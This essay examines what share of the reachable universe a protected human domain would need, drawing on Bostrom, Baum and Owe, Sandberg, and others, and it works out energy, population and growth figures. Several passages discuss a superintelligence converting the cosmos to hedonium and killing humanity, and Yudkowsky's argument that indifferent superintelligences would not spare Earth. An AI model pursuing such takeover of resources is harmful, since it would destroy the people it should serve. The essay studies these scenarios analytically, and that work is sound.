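# How much of the reachable universe a protected human domain would need

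## Bostrom's claim that humanity needs only a small share

In writing about the far future, a human domain is a region of space and matter that humans and their descendants keep for themselves while other beings or machines use the rest. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies recede faster than any ship could follow, and a civilization that sets out from Earth can reach only a large but limited number of galaxies. The galaxies it can reach at a given speed make up the reachable universe. A human domain's share is its resources (stars, matter, energy) divided by all the resources in the reachable universe.

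The size of that share matters when someone proposes another use for the galaxies. In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 219), the philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly suggests that a machine more intelligent than people could devote almost the whole accessible universe to whatever has the most moral value and still leave humanity the Milky Way, which is a trivial fraction of the total. He offers this as a way around a problem in deciding what goals the machine should have.

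### Morality as a machine's goal

Andy Fitch opens *Letter from Utopia*, his interview with Bostrom, with a working definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every field of interest. Bostrom argues that if nobody could oppose such a system, it could send out von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. Its original values would then determine how it used everything the probes gathered, so whoever chose its final goal would also decide what happened to the galaxies.

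Bostrom doubts that anyone could choose a good goal by writing it down directly. He notes that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even someone who bets on hedonism, the view that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue, still has to decide whether two exact copies of a brain state hold twice the pleasure of one. Bostrom would rather leave part of the choice to the machine. Bostrom (2003) had already argued, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking.

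One way of handing over the choice is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The machine would act on what people would wish if they knew more and had thought longer, but only where those improved wishes agree. The goal that leads to Bostrom's scenario is moral rightness. The machine would work out for itself which actions are morally right and do them, without reference to human wishes. Bostrom sees some advantages in this. Nobody would have to settle whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough, and the machine would still act well if humanity's improved wishes turned out to be odious. Its designers could have it fall back on extrapolated volition or switch itself off if it concluded that there are probably no moral truths.

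The drawback is that the right action may be one that people would not choose even if they were wiser and better informed. Bostrom therefore considers a gentler goal, moral permissibility, under which the machine takes the morally permissible action that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. How much gentler this is depends on which ethical theory is true. If morality consists of a few constraints, such as a ban on killing, the machine can respect them and still do nearly anything that people want. But on some theories only the best available action is permissible, so human preferences can only break ties, and moral permissibility demands as much as moral rightness.

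### The hedonium scenario and the Milky Way

Hedonistic utilitarianism, which Bostrom calls hedonistic consequentialism, is a theory of this maximizing kind. It holds that an action is right, and permissible, if and only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Bostrom supposes that the theory is true and that the machine knows it. The machine might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. It would probably do this by building enormous computers and running pleasurable experiences on them.

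Humans have no place in this plan because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. In an earlier chapter of the same book, Bostrom (2014) lists ways a machine whose only goal is pleasure could produce it with fewer resources. It could simulate the brain's reward circuitry without memory, perception, planning or language, simulate minds coarsely instead of neuron by neuron, and let many minds share most of their machinery. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a later paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being with superhuman efficiency at turning resources into well-being. A human body uses atoms less efficiently than such beings would, and Bostrom concludes that "a likely consequence is that we all die." He adds that people would lose more than the rest of an ordinary life, since a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and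 richer lives.

Readers disagree about whether this would be a bad outcome. According to the hedonium entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, some people who think happiness is the only value welcome the prospect, while others consider it undesirable and take that as evidence that happiness cannot be all that matters.

Bostrom considers a smaller sacrifice, in which people agree to let everything become hedonium "except a small preserve, say the Milky Way". A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. In the Milky Way, humans and other animals could survive and thrive, civilizations could last for billions of years, and people could develop into something beyond the human. The machine would realize a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" without anyone having to die for it. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this option.

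Bostrom acknowledges that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, keeping the Milky Way for humanity is impermissible, because converting it too would yield more pleasure. A machine with either of the moral goals would therefore refuse the compromise. People would have to build in the exception beforehand by giving the machine a less demanding goal, which would mean admitting that they do not put moral permissibility above everything else. Bostrom thinks they could still place great weight on morality.

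His remaining argument, on page 220, is tactical and may persuade a hedonist more than the appeal to human interests does. If the morally best plan is so demanding that nobody will carry it out, promoting a nearly ideal plan that is more likely to succeed may be better even on purely moral grounds. For a hedonist, the value of that trade depends on how much the preserve takes away.

Others have proposed similar bargains with domains of very different sizes. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) contains a version, described there as "theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective", in which everything becomes utilitronium (matter arranged for the most utility) except a "negligible island (or archipelago) of minds". On HedWeb, the website of the philosopher David Pearce, the sea of hedonium begins only outside the Local Supercluster, which contains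 thousands of galaxies, though the writer puts a question mark after the size. So a "small" domain can mean a single biosphere, a galaxy or a supercluster, and the proposals look alike only because the universe is so much larger than any of these.

### What the passage assumes

Bostrom's compromise contains three claims, and each of them could be wrong while the other two hold.

One is that about a hundred billion galaxies would be available for hedonium. That is a common round number for the galaxies in the observable universe, but the reachable stars Bostrom counts elsewhere in the book would fill a few billion galaxies at most. To turn the count of galaxies into a share of resources, he also has to treat the Milky Way as an average galaxy. If it held ten times the average amount of usable matter and energy, its share would be ten times larger than the count implies.

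Bostrom also claims that one galaxy is sufficient. He describes the life that people could lead there but does not estimate how much space it would take. He does not say how many people would live there or whether their number would grow. The endnote to the passage cites two of his own essays. In one, he tries to convey how wonderful posthuman lives might be, and in the other, he argues that some such lives could be good for people who exist now. Neither topic bears on how much space those lives need.

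How long the domain must last also matters. Bostrom writes of "billions of years", but he says elsewhere in the book that the universe will remain hospitable to information processing for at least trillions of years. He estimates that a typical star shines steadily for about 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years (own arithmetic). A domain that supports its inhabitants comfortably while its present stars shine might stop supporting them before the machines outside have used up their own supplies.

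Bostrom judges the sacrifice by the fraction of the possible good that it costs, so the loss of one galaxy matters less as the number of other galaxies grows. The amount of pleasure that the Milky Way could have produced stays the same, which is why Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, denies that making this sacrifice is compatible with taking morality seriously. Bostrom gives no argument for preferring the fraction, but similar measures have since become common. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a "near-best future" as one with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. If value is proportional to resources, a human domain could take up nearly a tenth of everything within reach without the value of the future outside it falling below 90 per cent.

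Bostrom gives no calculation for any of these claims. Yet Box 7 of the same book calculates the number of stars and the number of lives they could support, so he could have made at least a rough estimate. The most likely reason he didn't is that the number of galaxies seemed to him so large that no estimate could matter.

A division of space also has to be acceptable under the moral theory that governs the rest of it. Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, part of an online reading group on the book, described the arrangement as a "spatial compromise" between morality and selfishness and asked whether it was likely to be very good by human standards. One participant supported the approach but thought it was limited because some moral systems give negative weight to certain things wherever they occur. If one group's ideal life is a noble struggle with more suffering than happiness,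 someone who cares above all about preventing suffering will object to it even in a distant galaxy.

Hedonistic utilitarianism is easier to satisfy than that, because pleasure in one place can make up for pain in another. A hedonist would still care what happened inside the domain. Inhabitants who were happy on balance would make up for a little of the value lost by not filling the domain with hedonium, while inhabitants who were miserable on balance would add to that loss.

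### The fraction forgone

A short formula makes the fractional claim testable. Let s be the domain's share of everything that is still within reach when expansion begins. Let d be the delay loss, the part of the reachable universe that slips out of reach because expansion starts later than it could have. After the delay, the fraction 1 − d remains, and the domain leaves 1 − s of that for other uses. The fraction forgone is therefore

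1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)

The fraction forgone expands to s + d − sd, which is about s + d when s and d are both small, because sd is then far smaller than either. This calculation treats the domain as worth nothing by the hedonist's standard, which is nearly true if human life yields only a tiny fraction of the pleasure that hedonium would yield from the same matter.

Bostrom's figure for s is 1 in 100 billion, and he mentions no delay, so d = 0. The fraction forgone is 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹¹)(1 − 0), or 10⁻¹¹ (own calculation). The hedonist would give up about a third of a millisecond out of a year's worth of pleasure.

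The same figure shows how strong his tactical argument could be. Suppose that a plan to convert everything has some chance of success, that a plan with a preserve has a slightly better chance, and that failure of either plan produces nothing of value. The hedonist should then back the preserve if it improves the odds by more than about one part in a hundred billion (own calculation). A proposal to spare everyone's life would very probably gain at least that much support. The required improvement grows with both s and d, and d may be above zero because the first probes have to start from inside the protected region.

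### Who lives in the domain

Whether a galaxy is enough depends a good deal on how many of its inhabitants are uploads, human minds that run as computations instead of in biological brains. In Box 7, Bostrom estimates how many lives of each kind the whole reachable universe could support. If people lived in O'Neill cylinders, which are rotating space habitats with artificial gravity, there might be 10⁴³ human lives of a century each. If they lived as uploads, each using about 10¹⁸ computer operations a second, there could be at least 10⁵⁸ lives of a hundred subjective years. The same stars would thus support about 10¹⁵ times as many uploads as biological people (own arithmetic), so a domain that seems cramped for biological people could have ample room for uploads.

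There are three responses to Bostrom's claim. One is that the Milky Way is enough, and perhaps far more than enough, because even an enormous population of people or uploads would use only a small fraction of a galaxy's resources. Another is that no fixed domain is enough for long, because a humanity that keeps growing will eventually fill it. The third, which includes Häggström's objection, is that the size of the share matters very little, because the loss is the lives that the domain displaces, and their number does not depend on how many galaxies lie outside it.

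## The case that one galaxy, or far less, is enough

People need very little energy compared with what a star gives off. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, while humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts in total. One second of the Sun's output would meet present demand for about 600,000 years (own calculation). Bostrom's other work supplies most of the inputs for a fuller estimate.

### What a star can support

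In calculations that predate *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ biological people, slightly more than Earth's current population. For uploads, he assumes that a star could power a planet-sized computer that does 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ at most, which gives 10²⁵ uploads per star. If the star is like the Sun, each upload would have about 40 watts (own calculation: 3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁵).

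A living brain uses about 20 watts, so Bostrom isn't assuming hardware that needs less power than a brain. His uploads outnumber his biological people by 10¹⁵ to one because he lets the uploads use all the starlight and the biological people almost none of it. If ten billion people shared the Sun's whole output, each would have 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, nearly 2,000 times what all of humanity uses today (own calculation). Living space limits his biological population, since he in effect allots one Earth to each star.

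The Milky Way has roughly 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars. Dividing them equally among the 8.2 billion people now alive gives each person about 30 (own calculation). Thirty stars could support 3 × 10¹¹ biological people or 3 × 10²⁶ uploads, so every living person could found a population about 40 times the size of today's world population within their own share. Astronomers' estimates of the number of stars range from 10¹¹ to 10¹², so each share could be between 12 and 120 stars.

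The least certain number here is the computing power needed to run a brain. Box 7 of *Superintelligence* uses 10¹⁸ operations a second instead of 10¹⁷, which cuts the uploads per star to 10²⁴ and raises the power for each to 400 watts. The requirement could be far higher if a faithful copy of a person has to track individual molecules. At 10²⁵ operations a second, a star would hold 10¹⁷ uploads, which is still 12 million for each person now living (own calculation). So even if the 10¹⁷ estimate were a hundred million times too low, the Solar System would have ample room. A philosophical doubt is more serious, because anyone who thinks that a computation cannot be conscious, or cannot be the same person as the brain it copies, should ignore the upload figures and count only biological people.

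The figure of 10⁴² operations a second depends on molecular manufacturing that nobody has built, but it is far below what physics allows. Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Bostrom's computer would use about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, over 100,000 times as much (own calculation). A computer's maximum speed also rises with its energy, most of which is in its mass, so the LessWrong post *On Eating the Sun* recommends the Sun as the best nearby source of mass-energy for computers. At that maximum speed, one kilogram would do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, 500 million times what Bostrom expects from a whole star (own calculation). Such a machine would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, and no one knows how to make it compute anything useful.

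The calculation in watts also errs in the other direction, by overstating the average star's output, because most stars are much fainter than the Sun. If the average star gave a tenth of the Sun's light, it would support 10²⁴ uploads at 40 watts each. Ten billion biological people around it would still have far more power than they need.

### Four sizes of domain

The table applies Bostrom's per-star figures to four possible domains (own calculations). The two population columns are alternatives, since uploads that used all the starlight would leave none for anyone else.

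| Domain | Light available | Biological people | Uploads | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Settlement and industry in space |
| Solar System | 1 star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ | Life around other stars |
| Nearby stars | 3,000 stars | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁸ | Nearly all of the galaxy |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁶ | Every other galaxy |

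Earth blocks a disc of sunlight 6.4 × 10⁶ metres in radius, and at Earth's distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of radius 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Earth therefore receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so the present population needs only one part in 200,000 of that to stay alive, though the crops and forests that supply this energy lose most of what they absorb. The main problem with a domain this small is how long it would last. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in about a billion years Earth will be too hot for oceans. That is less than the "billions of years" that Bostrom promised, unless the inhabitants or the machines outside shade the planet.

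Using the whole Solar System removes the limit on room. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, so at a thousand tonnes of rotating habitat per person it alone could house about 2 × 10¹⁵ people, far more than the table allows (own calculation). The Sun will shine steadily for about another five billion years, but a star never releases most of the energy it could supply. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a star radiates away about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each, a generous modern standard, need 10¹⁴ watts. If engineers could take the Sun apart and release its remaining fusion energy only as fast as those people needed it, the supply would last around 3 × 10²³ years (own calculation).

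The most ambitious uploads would also have put out the Sun. One reply to the post, also titled *On Eating the Sun*, objects to how casually people discuss this. The writer expects that under any vaguely democratic system many people, probably the vast majority, would want to live on Earth in their physical bodies. So the Solar System is large enough for either biological people or the most ambitious uploads, but the two groups would need its one star for conflicting purposes. A domain of several stars would let them separate.

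A few thousand stars would be more than enough for that. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, so 3,000 of them fill a sphere about 55 light-years in radius. But stars drift past one another at tens of kilometres a second, and at 30 kilometres a second a star crosses 55 light-years in about 550,000 years (own calculation). The domain's border would therefore need constant attention, because stars would wander in and out if the treaty defined the domain as a region, and the domain would soon be scattered among the machines' holdings if the treaty listed its stars.

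A whole galaxy avoids most of this, because gravity holds it together. Sandberg and colleagues expect the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small companions) to be entirely separate from the nearest large cluster in about 100 billion years. After that, accelerating expansion will keep outsiders from reaching the Local Group, so its border will need no defence. Andromeda will still be within reach of the Milky Way, so the Local Group might be easier to protect than the Milky Way alone. Gravity and expansion are the best reasons for Bostrom's choice of a galaxy, since the population figures don't require one.

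### Keeping only Earth

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), Baum and Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, make the fullest case for a small domain. They imagine a genie that can rearrange the accessible cosmos as fast as physics allows, but grants only one wish and does no moral reasoning of its own. They propose asking it to preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other Earth-life, and to optimize the rest for some conception of moral value. They leave open where the boundary lies, which values to optimize and what happens inside the preserved area.

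Baum and Owe mainly argue that neither side gives up much. Earth is a minute part of the cosmos, so an optimizer would lose very little by leaving it alone, and Earth-life has so far done almost nothing outside the Solar System beyond sending five probes on their way out. The probes are weak evidence that humans would give up little, because they show only what people have been able to do, and most of the humans who might want to live elsewhere have never had the chance. Baum and Owe do grant that the boundary could include the Solar System or "potentially even the entire Milky Way".

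They have other arguments that don't depend on the arithmetic. Preserving Earth may be worth more than anything that could replace it, even if preserving a dead planet is not, in which case the division would be the best outcome rather than a compromise. People who disagree strongly about the future might all accept it, which could prevent a war. The division is also a hedge, because if the machine misunderstands its instructions and fills the universe with something worthless (smiley faces, in their example), Earth will still be there unless the failure also breaches the boundary.

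Someone who wants as much moral value as possible, however, has no reason to spare Earth. Baum and Owe find the case against favouring humans merely for being human "absolutely compelling", and they admit that they cannot definitively reject full optimization. Some environmental philosophers value natural processes even where nothing lives, and would object to remaking the cosmos at all. Baum and Owe answer that it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. They also consider letting Earth-life and optimized beings live side by side, which might benefit both, but reject it because an Earth full of such beings would no longer be preserved. They leave unresolved the argument that if the future might contain infinite value either way, adding or subtracting a planet may make no difference to the sum.

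Baum and Owe defend what already exists, so the size of their domain depends on where Earth-life is now. Bostrom wants people to have room to develop into something beyond human, which takes more space, though how much more is unclear. A reader can therefore accept the argument for preserving Earth without accepting one for preserving a galaxy.

Keeping a domain small does not ensure that machines indifferent to people would spare it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence) argues that such machines would not spare the planet just because the Solar System is large. A machine that had surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson swarm) would give up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by letting Earth keep its sunlight. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune is about 77 dollars, but he does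 not give that amount to everyone who asks.

Several replies accept that conclusion for wholly indifferent machines but dispute whether machines would be wholly indifferent. One cites arguments by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, with which Carl Shulman largely agrees, that a superintelligence might care about people a little. Another suggests a fairer comparison, in which Arnault has seized a company that earned its founder $77 a year and the founder asks to keep that sum as a pension. A third commenter likens Earth to a national park, and a fourth points out that parks tend to occupy land of low economic value. Caring a little may also not be enough, because a machine willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival will let them die if survival costs two.

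How much a machine would give up by sparing Earth depends on what is scarce. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it has about 1/450 of the mass of all the planets and roughly half of the rock and metal in the four inner ones (own calculation). For a machine short of building material, sparing Earth would be a real sacrifice in the early years, even if it became trivial later. This doesn't affect Bostrom's version, in which people give the machine a goal that includes the preserve. Yudkowsky's point is that the machine must have such a goal.

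### Whether people would want more

Whether a domain is enough also depends on how much people want. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) call values "resource-satiable" if a modest amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. They imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of output would fund a basic income of 40,000 dollars a year for everyone on Earth, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment. World output would have to rise to about 6 quadrillion dollars, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. That is about six doublings, which would take about two centuries at the past century's pace.

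Even an economy 75 times larger would fit inside the smallest domain. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, or less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth (own calculation). The waste heat would be a drawback, because it would warm the planet roughly as strongly as greenhouse gases do now. With a larger domain, people could move the factories into space.

From examples like this, Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world the size of a gift matters much less than whether there is one. An extremely rich state that spends 0.1 per cent of its income on the world's poor might do nearly as much good as one that spends 10 per cent, so the main aim is to avoid a state that spends nothing. They call the willingness to give at least a little "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematicians' symbol for a very small quantity. It applies to values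 that people oppose only because of the resources they use. A human domain fits this condition well for a hedonist, who objects only to the matter and energy it uses.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom apply similar reasoning to dividing resources between humans and digital minds. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. By a total utilitarian's standard, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that for ordinary humans it may be "90+%" as desirable as having everything themselves, because the total would be so much larger than today's wealth.

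The paper doesn't derive the 90 per cent, and it would be a mistake to cite that figure for a single galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, so 0.01 per cent would be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ stars, or between 400 and 40,000 Milky Ways (own calculation). That share is far larger than the preserve in *Superintelligence*. Still, the judgement looks reasonable on a much smaller scale. One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would give each living person about 5 × 10¹² watts, a quarter of the world's current power use.

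Uploads might be harder to satisfy than biological people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind can buy extra subjective years by running on faster hardware, and that at low speeds the years gained are nearly proportional to the money spent. A human who became an upload could do the same, and could also enlarge their mind. A rich upload would therefore still have things worth buying long after a rich biological person had run out of them.

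A single star could power a very large expansion of human minds. Suppose that all 8.2 billion people become uploads at 40 watts each and speed themselves up a million times, with power use rising in proportion. Together they would use about a billionth of the Sun's output. If each then also expanded to a billion times the hardware of an ordinary mind, they would use about 86 per cent of it (own calculation). Power use would rise faster than this near the physical limits of speed, but the galaxy leaves room for a further increase by a factor of about 3 × 10¹¹.

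Some wants have no such ceiling. People who want more than their neighbours have will never all be satisfied, but a larger domain would not help them, because, as Shulman and Bostrom put it, the pleasure of status is structurally scarce. Bostrom and colleagues think the desire for power levels off for most people, who would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives. Of these wants, only the desire for more people, whether children or copies, could fill a galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues expect that without a population policy, population growth would eventually push incomes down towards subsistence. The case for a small domain therefore depends on the population staying within some limit, however high.

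### Saving energy for a colder universe

So far we have assumed that a joule yields the same amount of computing whenever it is used. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it will yield vastly more in the far future, when the universe is colder, so even a tiny domain could do an enormous amount of computing. To explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, they suggest that the aliens took control of their regions early and are now aestivating, the summer counterpart of hibernating, until the universe cools.

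Landauer's limit is proportional to the temperature of the place where a computer releases its waste heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, so that each step could be undone, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory. The coldest natural place to release heat is the background radiation that fills space, now at about 3 kelvin. As space expands, that radiation cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by the expansion. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

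Sandberg and colleagues conclude from this that the mass-energy of Earth, used at the end, would power more computation than the whole observable universe burned now. On their assumptions, Earth's 5.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms multiplied by 10³⁰ is about 100 times the 6 × 10⁵² kilograms they give for the observable universe. A realistic gain would be smaller. They note that below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum tunnelling, which cooling does not reduce, replaces heat as the main source of errors. Using the energy at that temperature, after about 270 billion years, would multiply the amount of computation by roughly 3 × 10⁸ (own calculation). In a footnote they mention "stay at home" civilizations, whose limited wants a local supply could eventually satisfy. They consider this strategy risky because others may expand in the meantime.

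Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that waiting for the universe to cool gains nothing until very late. They argue that a computer uses up negentropy, the gap between how disordered a physical system is and how disordered it could become. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky.

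They illustrate this with a hot body and a cold one. An engine running on the flow of heat between them can drive a machine that erases bits and pushes the resulting disorder into the colder body. This can go on until the two reach the same temperature, and the number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium they were at the start. The engine doesn't use the background radiation, so it can erase as many bits today as in a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues had implicitly assumed a store of energy that can do work but cannot absorb disorder, which forces the computer to release its disorder into the background radiation. But the present universe is full of matter that can absorb it.

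Waiting helps a civilization only when everything it controls has settled to a single temperature. The only remaining source of work is then the temperature difference between that matter and the sky. A civilization that keeps drawing on this difference as the sky cools gets almost nothing after the first round, while one that waits for the minimum temperature erases a number of bits inversely proportional to that temperature. Bennett and colleagues argue that even then it could do better at first by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using that as a new resource. A civilization has reason to wait only once it has taken control of all accessible matter and used it up. They caution that their model leaves out much of the cosmology, such as the thinning of the radiation.

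The reply is convincing on the main point because it identifies a specific assumption that the present universe does not meet. A defender of small domains therefore shouldn't count on the factor of 10³⁰. There may still be some gain from waiting, and a domain with a fixed border would benefit earlier than an expanding civilization because it would run out of new matter sooner. Only uploads could benefit, since biological people need surroundings near 300 kelvin and cannot postpone their energy use for a trillion years.

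The domain's share is the same whichever side of the dispute is right. If waiting multiplies the yield of every kilogram by some factor M, it multiplies both what the machines outside could do with the domain's matter and what they can do with their own, so M cancels from the ratio. This holds even if the people inside spend their energy at once while the machines wait, because the hedonist loses what the machines would have made of the domain, which is the same fraction of the total as before.

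## The case that a growing humanity outgrows any fixed domain

Critics of fixed domains doubt that the human population would stay within any limit. A population that grows by a constant percentage each year eventually exceeds any fixed number, so on this view humanity would outgrow a domain of any size, and a larger domain would only delay this.

### Filling the galaxy at 1 per cent a year

A population that starts at N₀ and grows at a yearly rate r reaches a capacity K after

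t = ln(K ÷ N₀) ÷ ln(1 + r)

years. Suppose that 8 billion people multiply at 1 per cent a year until they reach the 2.5 × 10²¹ biological people whom the Milky Way could support at one Earth's population per star. K is then 3.1 × 10¹¹ times N₀. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 26.5 and the logarithm of 1.01 is 0.00995, so t is about 2,660 years (own calculation). The same span separates the present from the seventh century BC.

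Filling the other galaxies would take less time than filling the Milky Way. Bostrom and colleagues' upper count of 10²⁰ reachable stars equals 4 × 10⁸ Milky Ways, which the population would fill in another 1,990 years. Filling 20 billion Milky Ways, roughly the number of galaxies light could still reach, would take about 2,380 years instead (own calculation).

Errors in the inputs barely change the date. A tenfold error in the capacity moves it by 231 years. The least certain input is the number of people per star, and Jones, a NASA engineer, puts it far higher than Bostrom does. In *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, he estimates that people eat only about a ten-thousandth of the solar energy that falls on their crops. Even at that efficiency, all the sunlight that reaches Earth could feed 143 billion people. A Dyson swarm would catch 2.2 billion times as much light, enough for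 about 3 × 10²⁰ people around the Sun alone, or 30 billion times Bostrom's figure. This difference delays the filling of the galaxy by only about 2,400 years (own calculation).

At 1 per cent annual growth, the population doubles every 70 years, so expanding the domain from one galaxy to two would postpone a shortage by only 70 years. This weakens growth as a reason to demand more space. Negotiators who expected such growth to continue would gain almost nothing by winning the second galaxy, but doing so would deny the whole galaxy to anyone who wanted it for something else.

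### Why light speed ends exponential growth

These dates assume that settlers can reach each star as soon as they need it. Anders Sandberg explained why they can't in a 1996 mailing-list post, *Re: accept no limits*. Nothing travels faster than light, and a bounded volume seems able to hold only a finite amount of information. Exponential growth of anything must therefore eventually slow to the cube of the elapsed time or less.

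If settlers leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light, after t years they occupy a sphere with a radius of t light-years. At 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, it contains about 0.017t³ stars, with room for 1.7 × 10⁸ × t³ biological people. (Jones counts 55 stars within 16 light-years, which gives a similar density of 0.0032.) For centuries the sphere has far more room than people need. But its volume grows by a fraction 3/t each year, which falls to 1 per cent in year 300 and continues to fall. The population still grows by 1 per cent a year and fills the sphere after about 1,890 years, when some 110 million stars hold about 10¹⁸ people (own calculation). Because stars thin out above and below the galaxy's disc, this would happen about 70 years earlier.

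From then on the population can grow no faster than the sphere. The population's maximum growth rate immediately drops from 1 per cent to 0.16 per cent a year, and by year 10,000 it is at most 0.03 per cent. These rates are averages across the whole sphere. Nearly all the new room is at the frontier, but most people live far behind it, around stars that filled up long ago, where there is room for a birth only after someone dies or leaves.

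Real ships would be slower. At a tenth of the speed of light, a population growing at 1 per cent a year would overtake the frontier after about 1,000 years, when the frontier would enclose only 17,000 stars (own calculation). Jones concludes that expansion into the galaxy "would allow continuing exponential growth", but he assumes ships of about that speed, which would need a million years to settle the whole galaxy. Even with his very crowded stars, the population would overtake his ships after about 3,800 years, when the frontier would be only 380 light-years from Earth (own calculation).

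Jones recounts how Thomas Malthus assumed in the late 1700s that food production could rise only by a constant amount per generation while population doubled. Farming technology proved him wrong about food, but his conclusion does hold for territory in space. No known technology travels faster than light, so the volume humanity can reach grows at most with the cube of time. That is much faster than the linear growth Malthus assumed for food, but exponential population growth eventually overtakes it.

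Humanity would therefore still face a limit on births even if a machine gave it the entire reachable universe. Physics and biology don't set a population at which a growing humanity would have what it needs. How much it needs depends on where people draw the border and what rules they adopt about reproduction, and the border mainly determines how many people there are when those rules start to limit births.

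### Growth in what each person uses

A population of constant size could also outgrow its domain if each member kept using more. Tom Murphy, a physicist who writes the blog Do the Math, extends the historical growth of energy use at 2.3 per cent a year, a tenfold rise every century, and finds that humanity would use the Sun's whole output in about 1,350 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites Murphy's figure of 2,500 years for the whole galaxy and notes that the speed of light must end the trend more than 500 years sooner. On the star density used above, the trend would end after about 2,100 years (own calculation), a little later than the Center's estimate but still before the 2,500 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that processing power cannot keep doubling at its historical pace for more than 600 years, even in a civilization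 that colonizes space at the speed of light.

Economic growth leads to similar numbers. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supposes in *This Can't Go On* that the world economy grows at 2 per cent a year. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, but the galaxy contains at most about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

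The economist Bryan Caplan rejected an earlier version of this argument, made by the economist Robin Hanson, in a post on Econlib (2009). He wrote that economics is about value, not matter, so once virtual reality is good enough, each person could preside over a simulated utopia while the number of atoms stayed the same. Hanson calculated in response that after 10,000 years at today's growth rate, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Caplan replied on Econlib by imagining a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine, inside which that person is a god.

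Karnofsky takes up the same objection in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He grants that people might discover an experience so good that the market valued it at 10⁷¹ times the world's annual output. But a risk-neutral person who valued it that highly would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. He also imagines a "perfect year" in which every second is worth as much as a whole year of today's world output, and gives one to every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that total in about 9,150 years. (Karnofsky uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only a little over a century.) He argues that nobody has a good reason to expect such growth from a trend a few centuries old, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

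On the size of a domain, Caplan has the stronger argument even if Karnofsky is right about the economy. The size needed depends on whether people would feel deprived inside a fixed border, and if richer lives come mostly from better simulations, lives could keep improving for a very long time without more stars. Caplan's machine doesn't help with a growing population, though, because every additional person needs some power and matter.

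### Uploads and copying

Raising a biological person takes about two decades, which keeps human populations from growing by more than a few per cent a year. Copying an upload requires only hardware, and the copy is already a trained adult. Shulman and Bostrom observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a population of digital minds could therefore grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

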